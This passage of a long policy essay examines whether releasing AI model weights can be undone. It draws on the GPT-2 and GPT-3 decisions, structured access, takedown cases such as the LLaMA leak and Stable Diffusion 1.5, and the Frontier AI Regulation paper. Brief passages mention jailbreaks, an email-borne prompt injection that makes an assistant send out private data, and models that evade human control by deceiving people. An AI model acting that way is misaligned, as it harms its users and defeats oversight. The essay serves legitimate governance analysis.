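They deliberately did not recommend restricting any particular kind of research, and they listed several reasons why restriction might fail. For instance, two harmless papers can be dangerous in combination, and a group that ignores an agreement to hold back can gain an advantage over those that keep it. They hoped that a slower ratchet would give society time to build defences. The premise was in print in July 2019, but they still used it to support the older argument about buying time.

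### Can defenders use what a developer publishes?

Delaying a model's release is useful only if people can build defences in the meantime. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, January 2020) examined the claim, common among critics of OpenAI, that publishing a dangerous model helps defenders more than it helps people who misuse it. The paper's framework weighs what each side gains.

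Attackers gain little from a publication if they could have worked out its contents themselves, and nothing if they cannot understand or apply it. Those who gain most fall between these groups, in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Where that zone lies depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps very capable people who had not quite reached it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper. Weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train the model.

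Defenders gain if they did not already know of the danger, if a remedy exists, and if they can distribute it easily. Software flaws often meet the last two conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and many computers then install it automatically.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a 2003 discovery about door locks, in which a researcher showed how to derive a large building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with a system that had no master key. As an extreme case, they asked whether scientists should have published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publication would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped either country defend itself, for example by building better bunkers.

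They thought misuse of AI was often more like the case of locks than that of software. In one recent fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to change. Automatic detection might help, but it would require scanning private calls and would raise some false alarms. A detector can also help attackers. When the team behind Grover, a news-writing model, used its detector to filter the model's articles, those that got through were harder to detect.

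Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is possible. The only benefit of publication they considered was security, so their conclusion was not a general argument for secrecy. Seger and colleagues cite their paper in 2023 work on open-sourcing.

The framework does not include irreversibility as a factor, but it helps show when irreversibility matters. A permanent release does temporary harm if society can adapt to the model quickly and easily, but the harm could last about as long as the copies do if the remedy requires people to change how they recognise one another.

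Their treatment of replication is more debatable. They accepted that a publication matters less if attackers would develop the same knowledge themselves. But they thought a researcher should disregard whether another group would soon publish it anyway, and ask what the whole field ought to decide. This rule is good for a community, since otherwise every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the next one, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a single release. By November 2019 two students had put a model of GPT-2's full size online, so OpenAI could not have kept such a model from anybody by withholding its own.

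### OpenAI's reasons for the GPT-3 API

OpenAI announced its API on 11 June 2020, seven months after it released the last GPT-2 model. In a Q&A below the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models.

OpenAI's first reason for offering an API instead of releasing the weights was that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could use an API.

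The third reason OpenAI gave was that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Because the company could not easily predict what people would do with its models, it thought it "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time than to release an open-source model whose "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

This sentence contains the full argument from irreversibility. Future uses are uncertain, harm may appear only after release, and by then the developer can't do anything about access. OpenAI updated the page in September 2020, but VentureBeat's launch report, *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, quotes the sentence, so it was almost certainly on the page at the June launch.

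OpenAI had not said this in any of its GPT-2 announcements, so the June 2020 page may be the company's first plain statement of the argument, although staff could have made it elsewhere. In the same set of answers, OpenAI said that one of its key concerns with GPT-2 had been malicious use, which is "difficult to prevent once a model is open sourced". The staged release had seemed to rest on an assumption like this, which OpenAI now made explicit. This is good evidence of how the company saw the matter in 2020, but weaker evidence of what it was thinking in February 2019.

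The API also let OpenAI reverse its decisions about access. The company began with a private test for selected customers, reviewed each application before it went live, and said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing. Reviewers asked how open-ended an application was, because a program that lets anyone generate unlimited text on any subject is easier to misuse than one with a narrow purpose. OpenAI could loosen these rules as it learned more, or tighten them again.

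It is hard to tell how much the safety argument contributed to the decision, because a company that cared only about revenue would also have kept the weights private. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. When OpenAI later described the decision in a comment to a US government agency, it quoted the commercial reason first and the one about adjusting access second. The reviews and prohibited uses turned away some paying customers, which suggests that the concern about misuse was real, though a company might do the same to protect its reputation.

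The second and third reasons are also somewhat in tension. If only large companies could run GPT-3, releasing it would have helped few spammers, at least at first. The argument about control still holds, because a spammer could have kept the file until the hardware became affordable.

### From publication to control

Even after the API, much of the discussion was still about publishing. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of companies, universities and campaign groups, issued recommendations on responsible publication. It addressed them to researchers, their managers, and the conferences and journals that accept their papers. The partnership defined its subject as "when and how to publish novel research" to gain the most benefit while limiting harm.

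Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought this left out the most promising option. A file of weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which does useful work on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information, an approach Shevlane called structured access. He wanted developers to ask how they should arrange access to a model, and to treat what to publish as one part of that question.

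Shevlane's case begins with the limits of withholding information. Researchers at Microsoft had worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute online had the full model, while those who could not replace the code were unable to use it. Shevlane argued that this is a general difficulty with technologies that have both good and bad uses, because nobody can tell users just enough to do only the good things.

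Shevlane added two problems. People pass information on, so a developer who shares a model with a chosen few cannot be sure that it will stay with them. Sharing is also irreversible, because someone who shares information "cannot later change their mind and revoke" it. Shevlane considered this serious because developers are bad at forecasting what a technology will do before people use it, and even a correct forecast can go out of date if other inventions make the model more dangerous or more people want to misuse it.

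That second reason goes further than OpenAI's sentence. OpenAI was worried about harmful uses it had failed to predict. On Shevlane's account, a developer could be right that a model is safe on the day of release and still regret releasing it years later. More testing before release would help with OpenAI's problem but not much with Shevlane's.

He wrote that GPT-2 did not count as structured access by this standard. The smaller models that OpenAI released first were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

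Structured access needs two kinds of controls. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what, and can be built into the model or set as rules around it. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data or refuse customers who want it for that purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy.

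Shevlane considered how to apply such controls to models that run on users' own machines. Researchers had designed models that stop working properly if anyone changes their weights, and others that perform well only with a secret key. A developer could also issue licence keys that expire, which would in theory let it withdraw a model after distributing it. If these methods were dependable, releasing weights would no longer be irreversible in practice. But Shevlane called the effort "an uphill struggle", since the developer is trying to control software on someone else's computer. He recommended hosting the model wherever possible, with exceptions such as self-driving cars, which may not always have an internet connection.

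He also suggested ways to keep some of the advantages of open weights. A host could let customers fine-tune a model after checking their proposed changes. It could also run outside researchers' analysis software on the model and send back the results, so that they could study how it works. Small laboratories that cannot afford to host a model could place it with a central organisation, which would decide who may use which abilities.

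The case for keeping weights private is easier to make when hosted access can deliver most of a model's benefits. The risk of an irreversible release then has to outweigh only the benefits that hosting can't provide, rather than everything that would be lost if nobody could use the model. How much hosting can provide depends on how well the host serves researchers and small developers, and in 2022 most of what Shevlane proposed for these groups did not exist.

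In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford called for shared norms on releasing large models and proposed a review board to consider researchers' requests for access. In 2023, Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's long report on GPT-2, set out a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access, API access, and downloadable models in between.

Solaiman's scale is useful because it shows that developers have options between "open" and "closed". It can also mislead about irreversibility, because release becomes irreversible once the weights can be downloaded, not gradually along the scale. Staged release fits awkwardly on the scale because it is a schedule, and each stage can itself be a permanent release, as it was with GPT-2.

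### Does structured access give developers too much power?

The obvious objection to hosted access, that whoever runs the computers makes the rules, is older than the API. Krakovna wrote in 2016 that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create advanced AI in a few hands. OpenAI started with the aim of preventing this. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of its founders, as saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". At the workshop behind the 2018 report on malicious use, some participants considered the concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

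Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, identified a conflict between two principles in the Montréal Declaration, a statement on responsible AI. One recommends restricting the spread of an AI system when its misuse is likely and would endanger the public, while the other holds that AI research should remain open and accessible to all. They thought that established procedures and institutions could ease the conflict by making release decisions legitimate and stopping laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

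In a similar first reply, Shevlane argues that the developer need not be the one who decides who gets access to which abilities. Governments could set standards for this, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and could require developers to give outside researchers access. Independent bodies could do some of this instead.

Shevlane's second reply draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who distinguished between different things that people call rights. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. He argued that if democracy means people deciding together how to use a technology, then releasing the weights undermines it, because they no longer have anything to decide.

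Finally, he doubted that wide access makes power more equal. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. An employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. A model's host, however, could refuse to serve a government that wanted to use AI for repression.

The point about handcuffs is persuasive for surveillance, where the user needs authority or data that most people lack, but less so for a general language model, which a small business or a student can use without either. The reply about regulation describes what governments could do, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who depends on a host in the meantime.

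Early experience with GPT-3 showed the difficulty of leaving access decisions to the developer. By September 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme. It had started with what it called a very limited number of researchers and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation, which may have been a sensible choice. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports structured access for researchers outside industry and recommends standard procedures for granting it, but leaves open how to keep such programmes from entrenching existing inequalities among researchers.

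Shevlane's argument from Hohfeld is the cleverest of his replies, but it leaves out immunities, which Hohfeld distinguished from freedoms and powers. An immunity protects a person from having their position changed by someone else. Anyone with a copy of the weights has one in practice, if not in law, because the developer cannot take the model away. Shevlane counts this as a danger, but it also protects the user. Government oversight, his remedy, does not replace that protection, since a government can also order a host to cut people off. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models on the day such an order arrived.

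## What happened when developers tried to take released models back?

In four well-documented cases between 2022 and 2024, a developer or hosting site tried to withdraw weights that the public already had. The first case came five months after Shevlane's chapter appeared. Each time, prominent copies disappeared but others stayed available.

| Model | When the public got the weights | Who tried to withdraw them | Delay | What stayed available |
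|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | June 2022 | Hugging Face | days | a full copy on the Internet Archive, among others |
| LLaMA | March 2023, through a leak | Meta | days to weeks | torrents and re-uploads |
| WizardLM-2 | April 2024 | Microsoft | hours | re-uploads and commercial hosting |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway | 22 months | re-uploads and hundreds of derived models |

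### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. The anonymous forum 4chan has a politics board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. Kilcher had fine-tuned the model on posts from that board and then run bots that used it to write more than 30,000 posts there in a few days. He put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

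After much internal debate, Hugging Face at first left GPT-4chan up because researchers might learn from it, but switched off the tool for trying it in a browser. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, explained this in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that a user named KCramer had opened on the model's page. Several users replied that the weights were the greater danger, since anyone who had them could generate abuse automatically and in bulk. Hugging Face hurriedly finished a feature for restricting downloads, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022).

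In the same discussion, one user complained that they could no longer load the model for research. Another replied with a link to a full copy on the Internet Archive, a non-profit online library. The archive's record for *GPT-4chan Model* (2022) dates the upload to 7 June, four days after the video.

Kilcher argued that GPT-4chan gave people nothing they could not get from GPT-J, the public model he had built it from. The Gradient's article countered that a ready-made model spares people the work of making one, and the project had taken Kilcher about three months. How much the surviving copies mattered therefore depended on how many people wanted such a model and could not have made their own.

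Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, proposed sharing such models the way hospitals share patient data for research. Applicants would describe their project and sign an agreement before they got a copy. Eight months later, Meta tried something similar with LLaMA.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to help researchers who could not afford to train large models themselves. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that, to prevent misuse, the company would license the models only for noncommercial use and approve applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case.

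On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of LLaMA's weights. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server that anyone could close to stop the sharing. The link spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add it to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but stood by its way of sharing models with researchers.

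Vetting applicants is a weak protection when each of them receives a complete copy. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

Within days, Meta began asking websites to remove the weights. Hugging Face posted one of these requests publicly, under the heading *Legal issue(s)*, and invited both sides to comment. The uploader replied that the copy was "a dataset dump" and pointed out two other copies on Hugging Face's site.

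In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 20 March 2023, Meta complained about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Meta alleged that most copies of the project infringed its rights in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub had published its record of this by the following evening. The notice removed the repositories but did not affect the torrents. In June, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability".

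Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". That is somewhat overstated, since many people with ordinary motives also downloaded the torrent. But takedown notices do more to deter people who care about the law, such as engineers whose company lawyers tell them to avoid leaked weights, than they do to deter spammers.

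On the Monday after LLaMA leaked, Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter that nobody knew the full abilities of such models, so each one in wide circulation was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability.

### Alpaca and other models built on LLaMA

On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a team at Stanford introduced Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported that they had made it by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instruction-following examples, for less than $600. In their preliminary tests, it behaved much like text-davinci-003, which OpenAI offered only through hosted access. The team put up a public demo and published its code.

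The Stanford researchers ended the Alpaca demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). This cut off all visitors at once because the model they had been using ran on Stanford's computers. But the training data and fine-tuning code stayed on GitHub. The team had not released Alpaca's weights and was waiting for Meta's guidance before doing so, according to AI Business' *That Was Fast*.

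The Stanford team had therefore kept control of its own weights but could do little to stop others from making their own version of Alpaca. Anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could follow the published recipe for a few hundred dollars. The recipe required LLaMA and made it more convenient to use, but neither Stanford nor Meta had planned to give the public both.

Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University also built their April 2023 model, WizardLM, on the smallest LLaMA, according to OSAI Index's *WizardLM*. Fine-tuned models like this make recall even harder, because fine-tuning changes the weights. A site that searches for exact copies of the original file will miss these models, and a developer who wants everything back has to find each one and argue about it separately.

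### WizardLM-2

A year later, Microsoft's WizardLM team provided the best test so far of a quick recall. Microsoft acted within hours and controlled the official pages, and no one disputed its right to delete them.

The team released WizardLM-2 on Monday 15 April 2024. Android Authority reported that Microsoft soon deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face, and that the researchers apologised the next day for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces offensive or harmful text. An employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) said Microsoft required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication.

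By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back on both sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet anymore. Businesses kept copies too. OctoAI, which sold access to open models, had put the larger version online just as Microsoft withdrew it. It kept offering the model and published its own toxicity results. Another host, DeepInfra, has a page for the smaller version, *WizardLM-2-7B*, under Microsoft's name.

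The stakes were probably low, because the larger WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which people could already download. But the timing matters for other models. A company that forgets to test a hosted model can switch it off for a day and correct the mistake, whereas the release of WizardLM-2 could not be undone after its weights had been public for a few hours.

Most developers would take longer to notice a problem, and much of the downloading happens early. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes downloads rising sharply after a model's launch and slowing after several weeks. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in the second month, many of the people who wanted the model will already have it.

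### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion makes images from written descriptions. Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich developed it, and another company, Stability AI, donated computing. The first public versions came out in August 2022, and Runway released version 1.5 on Hugging Face that October.

Stability AI immediately asked Hugging Face to take down version 1.5, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, posted the request in a public thread. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request, apparently within about a day.

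One commenter in the thread argued that it was too late to restrict the model because version 1.4 was already out, and people who disliked a filtered successor would not upgrade. Stability AI released such a successor, Stable Diffusion 2, the next month. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had removed sexual images from the model's training data and that other changes made it harder to imitate celebrities or named artists.

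The commenter was right about some users, including the most worrying ones. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, the image collection used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, included child sexual abuse material. They also called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. A 2024 case study by the Partnership on AI and the child-protection organisation Thorn found that offenders had widely used version 1.5 to produce abuse images. LAION published a cleaned-up dataset, but this did not change models already trained on the old one.

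Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) was written by campaigners who had been asking why Hugging Face still hosted the model and thought their questions had prompted the removal. People had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in the previous month. The campaigners called the removal a triumph, but noted that the model was still on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

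The model was also soon back on Hugging Face. An account called *SD v1.5 community* had a copy there by 7 September, nine days after the removal, and its page later showed 2.36 million downloads. ZXC172 posted another copy as an archive. A user called aki0327 got an error message on Runway's old page and asked on Hugging Face's forum for access to the model. The first person to reply gave the address of a repository with the same content.

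*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured each model's share of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, counting only models uploaded within the past year. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known new Chinese model, came first with 2.8 percent. An upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4 percent, and an archive copy had another 1.1 percent. Runway's original upload was too old to count, so both were copies that other people had made.

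Those figures do not show how many people were using the model. Longpre and colleagues point out that automated programs repeatedly download old models without doing anything useful with them, so they excluded older uploads. A re-upload of an old model passes that filter, and some of its downloads may come from old programs that somebody has updated with the new address. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as a rough sign of attention and reuse. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that Runway had taken the model out of circulation.

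### What can a takedown achieve?

The claim that a release cannot be undone held in all four cases, but these cases are not a representative sample. Journalists write about a withdrawn model when copies turn up elsewhere. If a student uploads a model that nobody wants and deletes it a week later, the recall may succeed, but nobody will report it. The cases support a narrower claim, that developers cannot count on recalling a model that people want.

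Takedowns have some limited effect. Hugging Face's decision to block GPT-4chan stopped at least one person who tried to load it in the usual way, though only until they asked for help. The replacement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have attracted fewer downloads than the original. If its 2.36 million downloads cover a month, as Hugging Face's counters usually do, that is about 40 percent of the figure for Runway's page. Some people would have used another copy instead, but others may have given up or moved to a newer model.

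Takedowns also influence organisations that have something to lose. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights until it heard from Meta. In 2026 a software project called Heretic removed its modified Llama models after a legal notice from Meta, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. OctoAI, by contrast, kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft deleted it, which suggests that businesses give less weight to a developer's change of mind than to a legal notice.

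Whether a developer can legally demand that others stop sharing a model depends on the licence. Meta had let researchers use LLaMA on narrow terms and kept the right to object when others copied it. The licence for Stable Diffusion granted everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the model, so Runway could stop hosting it but had given up the right to make others stop. Many developers choose irrevocable terms because businesses are reluctant to build on a model that its maker can later forbid them to use.

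A site's decision to remove a model also applies only to that site. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned thousands of models that people used to make sexual images of real individuals. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If all the large sites removed a model, that would deter more casual users, but not those with torrents or private copies.

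### Is obsolescence a partial undo?

There is good evidence that people stop using old models, so perhaps nobody needs to recall them. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the list of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next, a much higher turnover than for ordinary software packages.

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting a paper only if its results were produced with the model. Use of a typical model rose to a peak and then declined. The peak came about four years after release for models from 2019, but only a year and a half after release for those from 2023. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half the peak, and found that lifespan shrank by 23 percent with each later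 year of release. Compounded over four years, this means a model from 2023 would last roughly a third as long as one from 2019. Whether a model's weights were open made little difference.

For many purposes, replacing older models with newer ones has much of the effect of a recall. A company that wants a customer-service program will use a recent model, so a 2022 model's flaws will affect fewer customers each year.

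It is less reassuring about misuse. Unlike scientists, who name the models they used in their papers, offenders don't report which ones they use. Scientists usually want the most capable model they can get, but someone who wants to make abusive images may prefer an old model because the new ones are worse at producing them. The archive listing for Stable Diffusion 1.5 describes it as "several major generational upgrades behind", but offenders were still using it two years after its release. Hardware also gets cheaper, so more people can run an old model each year.

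Even when people abandon an old model, they usually leave it for a better one. If the replacement is also free to download, the original release matters less, and there is less reason to regret it. But this hardly restores the situation before the release, because the public now has even more capable tools. The old model also remains as capable as it was when it came out. If it could help with a particular crime then, it still can after better models appear, unless potential victims have improved their defences.

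Hosted models become obsolete too, but their developers can decide when to end access. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, Anthropic gives 60 days, and customers of preview models may get as little as two weeks. Researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely, as Trišović notes, and so can anyone else who kept a copy.

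## How did the frontier regulation paper of July 2023 use the argument?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was published on 6 July 2023, four months after LLaMA leaked. It argued that governments should regulate the most capable AI models before the public gets access to them, and one of its three reasons was how easily models spread. Its 24 authors were researchers and policy specialists at universities, think tanks, a law firm, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They included Jess Whittlestone, who had helped to describe the access ratchet in 2019. They noted that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim in the paper.

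"Frontier AI Regulation" defined a "frontier AI model" as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Such a model might, for example, let a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, or evade human control by deceiving people. The paper took the view that no model then in use had such abilities, but called it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

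### Three problems that make one another worse

The argument starts from the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. As developers add computing power and data, a language model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers had seen this with unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test a general model on every task. Its abilities can also grow after release, as users fine-tune it, connect it to tools such as search engines, or find better ways to phrase requests.

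Some researchers call these sudden improvements a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring, in which a model may get steadily closer to the right answer but score nothing until it gets there. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would predict them. This dispute matters less for weight release than it seems to, because even if every skill grows smoothly with a model's size, users can still discover something in the second year after release that the developer's tests missed.

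The next difficulty is preventing misuse of a model once people can use it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends out its owner's private data. And developers often cannot tell good uses from bad ones, because the same skill at persuasive writing can serve a company's internal communications or a propaganda campaign. Hosted models have these problems too, but a host can respond to each new trick as it appears.

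Finally, models proliferate, whether through release, theft or replication. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that running a finished one is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse such a model than to make one. For example, a group with $100,000 could not pay for a $50 million training run, but if the weights were released or leaked, it could rent machines and run the model.

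This gap in cost also makes the proposed regulation practical, because only a handful of rich companies would have to comply. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could one day create frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to build defences.

The three problems give a strong reason to withhold weights only in combination. If developers could find every dangerous ability before release, they could publish the safe models and withhold the others. If a model could not spread, they could withdraw it when a dangerous ability was discovered. Anderljung and colleagues make the point most clearly in a footnote, where they write that people may not know how important it is to stop a model from spreading "until after it has already been open-sourced, reproduced, or stolen".

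The unstated premise of that footnote is that releasing weights cannot be undone. If a developer could recall every copy, a problem discovered late would do harm only until the recall. Since it cannot, clean test results on the day of release are weaker evidence for publishing the weights than for opening an API, because the weights have to be safe for as long as anyone keeps them, while the API has to be safe only until somebody notices a problem.

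### The May 2023 paper on testing

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had set out half of this reasoning two months earlier, in May. It urged developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, and whether it was inclined to. Its lead author, Toby Shevlane, had proposed structured access and by then worked at Google DeepMind. Anderljung, Whittlestone and several others worked on both papers.

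Shevlane and colleagues warned that tests would miss some risks. A model might become more dangerous by using other models that did not exist when it was released, or society might be less resilient than expected. They also pointed to GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems much better when prompted to reason in steps. That result appeared in January 2022, about 20 months after OpenAI announced the model.

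They recommended continuous review, in which a developer keeps testing and monitoring a model and can "adjust or terminate the deployment" at any time. This requires hosted access, as do most of the precautions they listed, such as limiting the number of users, filtering outputs and forbidding certain applications. They did not say what would happen to continuous review once the weights were public, but the July paper did.

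According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, tests of this kind have since become "central to understanding AI catastrophic risk". Better tests should reduce the number of dangers discovered late, but testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

### How fast do models spread?

Anderljung and colleagues supported the claim about proliferation with five examples:

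| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces | the developer, NVIDIA, open-sourced it | immediate | deliberate release |
| LLaMA | users posted the weights on several websites | about a week | leak |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | about 3 months | imitation of a hosted model's answers |
| GPT-3 | Gopher, from DeepMind | about 7 months | another laboratory trained its own model |
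| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | OpenFold | about 2 years | researchers replicated it and open-sourced the result |

Only the StyleGAN and LLaMA examples involve the public getting the original weights. Any deliberate release is "immediate", so the StyleGAN entry gives little information about speed. The time until misuse is more informative. NVIDIA released the model in February 2019, and investigators found fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces later that year.

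The other three examples concern replication and vary in quality. Alpaca was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Anderljung and colleagues noted evidence that this method does not match the larger model's abilities. Alpaca also started from LLaMA's weights, which Meta was sharing with approved researchers, so it was not an independent replication. DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher seven months after GPT-3 was announced, but did not announce it for another year. Gopher meant that one more wealthy laboratory had such a model, which is very different from criminals having one.

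A developer deciding whether to release weights would find it useful to know how long it will be before anyone can download an equally good model from somebody else. Only OpenFold provides that figure, which is two years. If AlphaFold 2 were typical, withholding a dangerous model would allow about two years to prepare.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that five chosen cases cannot show what is typical, and that some of the examples may be harmless or beneficial. Their list also leaves out models that failed to spread. It is decent evidence that hosting a model does not contain its abilities for long, which supported their case for regulating development as well as release. It is weaker evidence that a release cannot be undone, and the LLaMA leak alone would have supported that point nearly as well.

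### The comparison with embargoed security flaws

Anderljung and colleagues compared withholding frontier models to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until a patch is ready. They wrote that it "may be prudent" to avoid open-sourcing the potentially dangerous abilities of frontier models until safe deployment is "demonstrably feasible".

EFF had rejected a similar comparison in 2019 because nobody could patch people's willingness to believe fake news. The comparison is also difficult to apply to weights because a developer cannot make people who hold released weights install a fix. A software embargo works because the company can still send a patch to people who already have the program, and most of them want it. With weights, the fix has to come before the release and survive fine-tuning by people trying to undo it. If no safeguard can do that, the embargo becomes a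 permanent ban.

The comparison with software patching works better if the fix is made to society's defences rather than to the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and they expected individual models to become less risky as society got better at managing the risks. An embargo on releasing weights could end once the relevant defences were in place, though someone would still have to decide which defences were enough.

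Another difference is that people go without the useful product while a developer withholds weights, although hosted access can supply part of its value. During a software embargo, they keep using the program and miss only a description of its flaw.

### What the paper recommended for open release

Anderljung and colleagues wanted tighter limits on releasing weights for frontier models only. They wrote that open-sourcing could be "an important public good", because it makes AI cheaper to use and lets academics study larger models than they could otherwise afford, which helps the public hold developers to account. They counted any model freely available online as open-sourced, even if its licence restricts its use.

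In a summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, three of its authors, are less tentative than the paper. They call non-proliferation of frontier models "essential for safety" and recommend "greater restraint" in open-sourcing them.

The full paper sketches four levels of risk. At the lowest, a model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even after later improvements, and needs no special restrictions. A model with both dangerous and safe uses needs strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. At the highest level, if severe risks remain whatever the developer does, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

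The remaining level matters most for irreversibility because it covers models whose tests found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty. Anderljung and colleagues suggested restricting the transfer of these models' weights to high-risk parties and monitoring the models for perhaps 12 months. In practice this would rule out public release during that time, since a public release would also give high-risk parties the weights. If nothing alarming turned up, the model might move to the lowest level. A year is a reasonable compromise, but monitoring GPT-3 for that long would have missed the discovery about step-by-step reasoning.

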